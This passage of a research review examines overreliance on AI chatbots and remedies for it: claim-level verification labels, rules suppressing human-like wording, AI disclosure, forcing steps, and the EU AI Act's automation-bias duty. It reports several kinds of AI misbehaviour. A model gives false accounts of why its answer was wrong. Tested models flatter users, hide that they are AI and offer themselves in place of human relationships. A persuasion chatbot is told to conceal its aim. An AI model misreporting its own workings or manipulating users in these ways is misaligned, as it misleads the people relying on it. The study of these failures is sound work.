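Zhan and colleagues heard both views from the ChatGPT users they interviewed. One thought that content restrictions and disclaimers showed people the system's limits and so guided their trust. Another feared that people would stop thinking critically once they heard the system was "vetted" and "regulated". Six of the 12 wanted a third party to verify answers, but one interviewee pointed out that users would then have to ask whether the verifier was reliable, "like a never-ending loop". These are opinions about hypothetical safeguards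 rather than observations of behavior.

Research on news labels gives an indirect reason to take the fear seriously. When some false headlines carry warnings, readers may assume that headlines without one have passed a check, including false ones that nobody has checked. Psychologists call this the "implied truth effect". Users might likewise assume that a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer has checked the answers it does give. The comparison is imperfect, because those answers may really have passed a check against the chatbot's rules, which would justify some extra trust.

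Higher overreliance on those answers need not mean that users accept more errors in total. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 draft answers are wrong, and that users would accept 70 of these if there were no check. A check removes 80 of the wrong answers, but it makes users so confident that they accept 95% of the remaining 20, which is 19. Overreliance has risen from 70% to 95%, yet the number of accepted errors has fallen from 70 to 19. If $a_0$ is the acceptance rate for wrong answers without the check and $a_1$ the rate with it, the check reduces accepted errors whenever the share it catches, $d$, satisfies

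$$d>1-\frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

With these acceptance rates, it has to catch only about 26% of the errors.

The check catches no errors that the rules don't cover, but it may still make users trust those errors more. Suppose the assistant correctly replies that the powder and the tablets don't go together, then adds, falsely, that the powder is safe during pregnancy. If the policy deals only with combinations, the check can find the first claim valid and ignore the second. A "verified" label on the whole reply would then make the false claim look checked too. For every 100 uncovered errors, if acceptance rises from 70% to 95%, users accept 25 more. With a check that catches 80% of covered errors, users accept fewer errors overall only if the rules cover at least a third of all errors.

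A designer could label each claim separately, for instance as "checked against the tablet leaflet" or "not checked". This would avoid implying that the check covered everything, but it depends on users reading the labels, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link. To test whether such labels help, researchers could show people the same answers with no label, with one label for the whole reply, and with a label for each claim. They would need to count the errors people accepted separately for claims the rules cover and claims they don't.

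## Rules on human-like wording

A reply can follow every rule about subjects and claims and still mislead people through its wording. Suppose the medicine assistant answers, "I've looked into this for you, and I'd worry about taking both." The advice is right, but the wording also suggests that someone investigated the question and cares about the outcome. "Both products contain paracetamol, so do not take them together" gives the same advice with a reason the user can check. Rules on wording are meant to replace the first kind of sentence with the second.

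### How wording suggests a mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. The ELIZA effect, named after a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, occurs when people read more understanding or empathy into a computer program than its workings justify. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, connect the effect with an inference that used to be reliable. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. Descartes considered it the only reliable outward sign of thought. Now language models produce fluent text too, and Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The term implies that the impression may be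 stronger than the evidence supports, but not that it is always false.

People can think a system is competent without thinking it has feelings, and over-trust depends mainly on how competent they think it is. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how human-like a chatbot's design and conversation were. Many groups of users rated the more human-like versions as more human-like, but the change had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious they thought the chatbot was. A friendly style may therefore inflate users' confidence less than its critics fear.

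Specific statements about the system can mislead users. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked a model to calculate a SHA-256 hash, a code that a computer derives from data by fixed steps. When the user asked why the result was wrong, the model's replies gave the cause as a copying error, then as laziness and the choice of a "fast mode". According to Brosnahan and Lipińska, no such processes had taken place. A user who believed these explanations would misunderstand the system and might expect the next answer to be right if the model tried harder.

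### Seven rules for a programming assistant

In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Marek Miller (2026) proposes a "voice model", a short list of rules that developers add to an assistant's instructions. (He is not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) He argues that "I've fixed the bug" implies that somebody has checked the repair, whereas "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the programmer to check it. The table lists his rules and the number of human-like markers he counted with and without them.

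| What the rule suppresses | Instead of | The assistant writes | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | "Let me read the file." | "Reading the file." | 735 → 1 |
| Emotion | "Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test fails." | 119 → 0 |
| Hedging that implies a doubting mind | "It seems like it might be." | "Unverified." | 116 → 23 |
| Preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | The speed of each option | 3 → 1 |
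| References to a shared past | "As mentioned earlier…" | The fact itself | 4 → 6 |
| Conversational framing | "So the issue is…" | "Parser fails at depth > 3." | 178 → 2 |
| Greetings and pleasantries | "Happy to help with your code review!" | "Reading the diff." | 78 → 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1,233 → 33** |

Enforcement has three layers. First, the assistant loads the rules from a configuration file at the start of each session, which makes human-like wording less likely. Second, small programs called hooks scan the output after the assistant uses a tool and flag forbidden patterns such as "I". Third, the programmer can correct any remaining violations, and a memory file carries the correction over to later sessions. None of these layers guarantees that a reply will obey the rules, whereas formal rule sets can block a claim outright.

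The experiment tested only the first layer. Miller gave 30 programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The model did each task 13 times with the rules and 13 times with no special instructions, producing 780 short conversations. With the rules, markers fell by more than 97%, and 93% of conversations contained none.

These figures measure text, not how much users trust the output or how often they check it. The test is also partly circular, because the instructions name some of the words the program counts, such as "unfortunately". A second measure, which estimates how human the author of a text seems, moved in the same direction. But Miller's version of it is biased towards scoring sentences without a first-person pronoun lower, and the rules had removed nearly all of those pronouns.

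Replies written under the rules were 49% shorter. This explains only a small part of the drop in markers, which still fell from about 6 to 0.3 per 1,000 words. The shorter length matters more for usefulness, because Miller did not check whether the rules removed only chatter or also explanations and warnings that a programmer needs.

A rule on wording also cannot make a false statement true. If the assistant never ran the test, "The test passes" is as false as "I verified that the test passes". A programmer may find the shorter sentence harder to question because it looks like output from the testing software. Miller proposes a study to measure whether programmers check more and find errors sooner when the assistant's output sounds mechanical.

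### A longer list of possible edits

The seven rules came from one researcher's reading of model output. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) started from 20 earlier papers, then asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite AI-generated replies to make them seem less human. The participants worked on 700 replies, and two people judged each one. At least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of the replies.

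The researchers catalogued 28 types of edit from the papers and the rewrites. The catalogue includes most of what the voice model suppresses, but also edits that add something, such as a source, an admission of the system's limits or a statement that the text comes from an AI. Participants also removed advice, speculation about the future and information that the user hadn't asked for. A long, thorough answer gave some of them the impression that someone had thought about it.

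Some edits conflict. Participants deleted "maybe" from factual statements because doubt seemed human, but added similar words to opinions so that the system would not seem to hold a view. Other edits defeated their own purpose. One person changed "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI", which discloses that the speaker is an AI but keeps the invented past. Participants also considered mistakes human-like and corrected them. Correcting a false statement helps the reader, but fixing only the spelling of a wrong answer removes a sign that the text may be unreliable.

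Participants could flag only the cues they noticed, and the study did not test whether the edits changed what readers believed. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human, which does not measure reliance.

### A code for social conversation

Chatbots that people use for company or personal advice raise different problems from programming tools. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a "Social AI Design Code" developed with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Its three principles are that a chatbot should be open and consistent about not being human, protect relationships between people, and avoid tactics that prolong conversations beyond what the user wants. These are defaults, so an informed adult can still request role-play. The table compares the code with the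 other two proposals.

| | Voice model | Catalogue of edits | Social AI Design Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | Forbidden | Removed | Allowed, but not a "we" that includes humans |
| Uncertainty | Stated as a property of the evidence | Sometimes removed, sometimes added | No rule |
| Disclosure of being an AI | No rule | Added | Required when users seem to take the chatbot for a person |
| Claims to feelings | Forbidden | Removed | Forbidden |
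| Unrequested praise | Forbidden | Removed | Forbidden |

The EUDAIMONIA test measures how often models break this code. Its 969 opening messages come from real conversations with ChatGPT, two-thirds of them rewritten. Each message can lead a model to break one or more requirements, which gives 3,147 checks. Huang and colleagues ran 26 models and had another model judge the replies. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

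Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the code in 28.6% of checks, although it scores higher than Grok-4.7 on general tests of ability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason before answering made no real difference. In conversations of two to five turns, models broke at least one requirement more often than in single replies, partly because they had more chances to do so.

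Across all the models, the most common failures were not disclosing that the chatbot was an AI and offering it as a replacement for human relationships, each with a violation rate of 63%. Flattery followed at 54%. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the test includes a check only where at least one of three older models had broken the requirement, which makes the messages unusually likely to lead to violations. Huang and colleagues also point out that a violation is behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

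Models released in September 2026 improved least at disclosing that they are AI, and an extra instruction may not be enough to fix this. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that longer persona descriptions made disclosure less likely. Instructing models to always disclose that they are AI when asked worked unevenly. With models from the company Hume, it helped when people typed their messages but hardly at all when they spoke.

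### What human-like cues do to users

Two experiments from 2026 tested human-like cues on users. In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 people in China a video in which an AI presenter gave advice about sleep. One version had a realistic figure who gestured, greeted viewers and addressed them directly. The other had a stylized figure who stood still and gave the information without a greeting. Both versions carried an "AI-generated" label throughout.

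The more human-like version gave viewers a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling that someone is there with them. It had no significant direct effect on trust in the information. A direct effect here is whatever remains after the statistical model accounts for the route through social presence and the presenter's credibility. The indirect effect along that route was significant, so the nonsignificant direct effect doesn't show that viewers trusted the information equally in both versions.

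The indirect effect is weak evidence too, because viewers rated presence, credibility and trust at the same time, and trust in the information may have raised the other ratings. The versions also differed in so many ways, including 28 seconds of extra video, that the effect of the wording can't be isolated. Both versions gave the same health information, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

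In the other experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots.

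This is the most direct evidence that a less warm style can reduce overreliance, but it is based on three wrong answers per person and questions worth ten pence each. The experiment compared two whole styles, so it doesn't show whether deleting "I" or "unfortunately" has any effect.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

A designer can also keep the wording and add a label. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the idea on 1,500 adults in Britain the week before this rule took effect. Each participant discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

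| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made practically no difference, although 98% of the people shown it remembered it afterwards. They had little to learn from it, because even without a label, at least 98% of participants knew they had been talking to a chatbot. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

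Disclosing the aim halved the persuasive effect, probably because it gave participants information they lacked. The notice quoted the instructions in full, including the order to hide the persuasive purpose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosing the aim from the effect of disclosing the concealment. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than false belief. Participants may have become better at resisting weak arguments, or they may have discounted all arguments.

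The result supports a common objection to rules about human-likeness, that people respond to a chatbot as a social partner even when they know what it is. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied accounts from teenagers who use AI companions and likewise found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. Like banal deception, such feelings can occur without a false belief, so telling people a fact they already know is unlikely to remove them.

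For a few people, a disclaimer may even feed a delusion. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that deeply involved users may decide that their companion is constrained or suppressed, not absent. Someone who believes this could take "I am only a program" as something the company forces it to say. Their argument is philosophical and concerns rare cases, but clearer labels would not fix the problem they describe.

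The objection counts less against rules on wording, because these remove the cues instead of adding a fact. But they can't remove every cue. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) observe in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* that people name their robot vacuum cleaners, which have no human-like wording. Labels remain useful for anyone who thinks a person is answering, and those are the cases in which models often failed the EUDAIMONIA test.

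### Whether neutral wording seems more authoritative

Plain wording might also increase over-trust, because people expect machines to be impartial and accurate. The risk is greatest when an edit removes hedges. "I think the powder is probably safe in pregnancy" sounds human but contains a warning that "The powder is safe in pregnancy" leaves out. Cheng and colleagues caution that edits to expressions of uncertainty can reduce or increase overreliance, depending on how an editor makes them.

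Whether a hedge is worth keeping depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and that users accept 60% of hedged answers and 90% of the rest. They then accept

$$0.6\times60+0.4\times90=72\%$$

of the wrong answers and, by the same calculation, 84% of the right ones. If an editor deletes every hedge and users treat all answers alike, both figures rise to 90%. Overreliance has grown by 18 percentage points. By the earlier break-even formula, with two possible answers and equal costs, the hedges are worth keeping only if the chatbot is wrong in more than 25% of cases, though the threshold would be lower for a question about pregnancy. If the chatbot hedged right and wrong answers equally often, the hedges would tell users nothing about which to doubt.

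Miller's rule about hedging is to write "unverified" instead of "it seems". This is meant to remove the impression of a doubting mind while still telling the reader that a claim is uncertain. That could work, but his experiment counted how many hedges disappeared and did not check whether plain statements of uncertainty replaced them.

There is some evidence against the objection. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants agreed less with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers than with the warm one's. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a chatbot's statements that it was an AI lowered US participants' trust in its competence and made them like it less. However, neither experiment isolated the effect of removing hedges. On this evidence, a designer would do better to remove displays of warmth from factual answers and keep expressions of uncertainty.

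### People who value the warmth

Warmth also helps some users. The teenagers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described comfort, recognition and a chance to practise relationships, as well as dependence and disruption to school and social life. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that people with a stronger desire for social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot. A rule that removes human-like cues may therefore have its largest effect, good or bad, on the people who most want company.

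Reminders that a chatbot is not human raise a similar concern. New York and California are among the states that require chatbots to give them regularly. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, and in extreme cases contribute to suicidal thoughts. They add that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, so a reminder could deepen their attachment. Their opinion paper draws on related research and did not test reminders, but it gives good reason to test them on isolated users before assuming they are harmless.

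Part of the conflict disappears if designers separate warmth from false claims. Suppose someone writes, "I have nobody to talk to tonight."

| Style | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Claims feelings | "I care about you, and I'll always be here. You don't need anyone else." |
| Warm, without claiming feelings | "That sounds like a lonely evening. Is there a friend or relative you could call?" |
| Mechanical | "Options: call a friend, call a relative, call a helpline." |

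The first reply encourages a false belief about the system and presents the system as a substitute for people. The second is kind and does neither, but its tone would violate the voice model. Miller wrote his rules for software development, where little depends on kindness. He suggests they could extend to other fields, but this is least convincing for conversations like this one.

Babel and colleagues would let a system's use determine how human-like it may be. For most applications, they recommend combining human-like features with openness about the system being a machine. They would allow a system to imply that it has its own goals only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and to claim feelings only in rare emergencies. This is more flexible than a single rule for every chatbot, but people often want facts and comfort in the same conversation. A frightened parent who asks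 about a child's overdose may need a kind reply, but the harm could be severe if that kindness led the parent to accept a wrong dose.

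## Effects outside short experiments

Many of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, tested one kind of remedy and used an AI system that was wrong far more often than current products are. A remedy that works under those conditions may fail on a different task or stop working once people get used to it.

### Three remedies on the same tasks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies directly. They gave 400 people in the United States either ordinary advice from GPT-4o or the same advice with one change:

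- a disclaimer, identical under every answer, that reminded people to verify the information
- red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left readers to draw the conclusion.

Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For the jars, advice counted as wrong if following it would not have improved the person's own estimate. Any movement towards the advice on the jars counted as reliance. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the first answer.

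| | Logic: overreliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. Both also seemed to increase under-reliance, though not significantly. Taken at face value, the break-even formula implies that highlighting helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements, and that implicit answers help only if it is wrong in more than about 30%. The true thresholds would be higher, because people who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

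In the jar task, only the implicit answer made a significant difference, and it increased under-reliance almost as much as it reduced overreliance. It left the last step of the calculation to readers, and some apparently decided the advice wasn't worth the effort. The results also depend on how reliance is defined. When Bo and colleagues counted people as relying on the advice only if they adopted it almost completely, highlighting significantly increased under-reliance, from 53% to 70%.

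The disclaimer was the only remedy that lowered both rates on the logic questions. This is surprising, because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice and so gave no clue about which to doubt. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. But the improvement in telling good advice from bad was only just significant (p = 0.04), it was one of 36 such comparisons, and nothing similar happened with the jars. The researchers also warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a repeated warning, and an experiment with four questions is too short to detect it.

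None of the remedies significantly improved the accuracy of final answers. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. Their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones, so it did not help them choose.

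Forcing steps have also had mixed results on other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who requested the AI's advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. They probably asked when they were unsure, and so had little basis for questioning the advice. Overall performance did not significantly change.

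Raees and Papangelis nevertheless list cognitive forcing among the interventions that had a positive influence on reliance, while several others had a neutral or negative one. Part of the explanation may be that forcing helps when people can find the mistake once they look for it. For example, someone who stops to think about a plate of food may notice the bread, but may see nothing new by thinking longer about two photographs of a stranger.

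### What larger collections of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, although only 171 of these results include a test of the AI working alone. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

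| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people on average, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the older data show no overall loss if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer synthesis finds a loss again, so the problem may not be fading.

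In one experiment in the 2024 collection, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With the birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

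In the 2024 data, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance. In the 2026 data, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. The explanations may have helped people recognize errors, or they may only have made people agree more often with a better AI, as in the experiment with Theta. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

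Telling people when they were wrong may matter more than giving them an explanation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

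In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (+0.30), but it rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so the experiments that provided it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Still, people plausibly need to see when an explanation has misled them before they can learn to recognize misleading ones.

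If this is right, remedies may work better in some everyday uses than in the laboratory and worse in others. A programmer soon finds out if a suggested command doesn't run, but someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event may repeat a false answer for years without anyone correcting it.

### Detecting false news without the AI

A remedy could also have a lasting effect by teaching people to recognize errors themselves. The conversations about conspiracy theories changed beliefs for at least two months, but a person can give up one false belief without getting better at spotting others. In the month-long study of 67 people mentioned earlier, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*) tested whether participants got better at spotting errors on their own.

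Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they

1. judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake
2. discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again
3. judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But they were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session, before talking to it again, than at the start of the first. This fall was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the two earlier sessions had taught them nothing measurable. On the new items that followed the conversations, accuracy was significantly lower in the last session than in the first, by 15.3 points, almost entirely because participants took more fake items for real.

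Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. Their study gives reason to worry but can't establish this, because no group did the same tasks without a chatbot. Participants may have been tired after the conversations or bored by the third session, and the later items may have been harder. The researchers had also removed the items that their AI misclassified, so the study tested people's reliance on a correct system and can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

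Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether they had improved. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical and later credited the AI with teaching them to recognize false news, although the group as a whole had not improved. Another participant, by contrast, said that the chatbot had done the checking and "I was fairly passive in this process".

Guiding questions were associated with better judgements of fake items later (r = 0.29), but not with better accuracy during the conversation, which was, if anything, lower (r = −0.18). A single-session test could therefore reject a design that helps in the long run. Playing devil's advocate was associated with much lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.56), which counts against it as a general remedy, but the chatbot did this in only six of the cases analysed. These correlations come from a search through 21 conversational strategies,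 so some are probably due to chance.

### How often users question a chatbot

People in an experiment know that someone is studying their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined about 98,000 real conversations, which contained 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next reply. Some users had shared their chats publicly, and the rest had agreed to let researchers collect them.

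A language model sorted the replies. It labelled a reply as "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. Both counted as scrutiny. If the user just carried on, the model labelled the reply as accepting. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label for about nine in ten of the sampled checking or challenging replies, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

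When an answer contained something to check and the user gave a relevant reply, the user scrutinised the answer 28.7% of the time. The next table shows how much higher the odds of each kind of scrutiny, relative to acceptance, were for answers with certain features.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 times | 1.04 times |
| Suggested checking or confirming | 1.23 times | 1.24 times |
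| Included a web address | 1.73 times | 1.86 times |
| Declined at least part of the request | 1.83 times | 2.09 times |

The figures for web addresses come from a simpler statistical model than the others. None of the figures shows what caused the scrutiny, since people who ask for facts may both receive more links and question more answers. But expressions of uncertainty made so little difference that a designer shouldn't expect a hedge alone to prompt many users to look for evidence. The answers also gave users little to check. Only 1.3% included a web address, and about 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though a small audit suggests that the software overcounted such appeals.

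Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%), perhaps because users can often see when technical advice fails.

Subtracting the 28.7% rate from 100% does not give an overreliance rate, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were wrong. A user who looked up an answer elsewhere and then carried on would also count as accepting it. The 28.7% figure may also overstate how well people check, because asking the same chatbot for confirmation is a weak test.

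Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed the same weakness in a study where they knew the errors, because they had planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They defined overreliance as how much the false information influenced the work participants handed in.

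People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to its replies. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. In the study of real conversations, that question would have counted as scrutiny. People who avoided the errors were more likely to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted.

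Liu and colleagues hope software could recognise these patterns and interrupt only the users who need it. That would address the main complaint about forcing steps, that they slow everyone down. However, the patterns are correlations from timed tasks in which the researchers told participants to use the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, someone who pastes a whole section may already have checked it, or may not care whether it is right.

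### When errors are rare

Better AI systems make fewer errors, but users then have less reason to look for them. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and reveals 80% of errors. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a user finds an error about once every five checks, or ten minutes. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes about 125 checks, or more than four hours.

A user's doubts also become less reliable as wrong answers become rarer. Suppose someone doubts 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 150 of the user's 225 doubts are justified, or two-thirds. If only ten are wrong, 6 of 105 doubts are justified, or about 6%. After many false alarms, the user may reasonably stop acting on such doubts. Users can also become less attentive. In laboratory searches modelled on baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare,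 which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Overreliance can therefore be very high without over-trust. A user who is 99% confident in a system that is right 99% of the time has judged it correctly, yet may accept all of its errors. As with the formal checks on claims, higher overreliance does not necessarily mean more accepted errors in total, because a more accurate system makes fewer errors. An accepted error is still dangerous if it concerns something serious, such as the dose of a medicine.

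Rare errors also make remedies hard to test, because only wrong outputs provide data on overreliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

wrong outputs in each group. The table shows how many people that requires if each judges 30 outputs, the typical number in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined.

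| Share of outputs that are wrong | People needed per group | Chance that a person sees no error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | practically 0% |
| 25% | 48 | 0.02% |
| 10% | 118 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,177 | 74% |

Even these numbers are too low, because the formula treats every judgement as independent, but a person who accepts one wrong output is likely to accept others. Users who test a system themselves face the same problem, since a system that gives thirty right answers in a row could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

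Researchers usually solve this by making the AI wrong more often, as Bo and colleagues did. But people who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be with a real product, so a remedy's effect in the experiment may not hold for the product. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of fictional weapons to baggage X-rays and telling the screener immediately afterwards. An AI service could also plant occasional errors and then correct them, but a user who closed the page before the correction would be left with a false belief.

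### The duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act will soon require attention to this problem in high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. Under Article 14, which Fischer and colleagues quote, such a system must enable the people assigned to oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency known as automation bias. This requirement applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

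Awareness is a modest requirement, since someone can know about automation bias and still miss a wrong recommendation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* argues that a law that depends on human oversight should also define the conditions that make it work, but acknowledges that these are not yet clear from research. The experiments on forcing steps and disclaimers support the same caution, and few of them tested professionals at realistic error rates.

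An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
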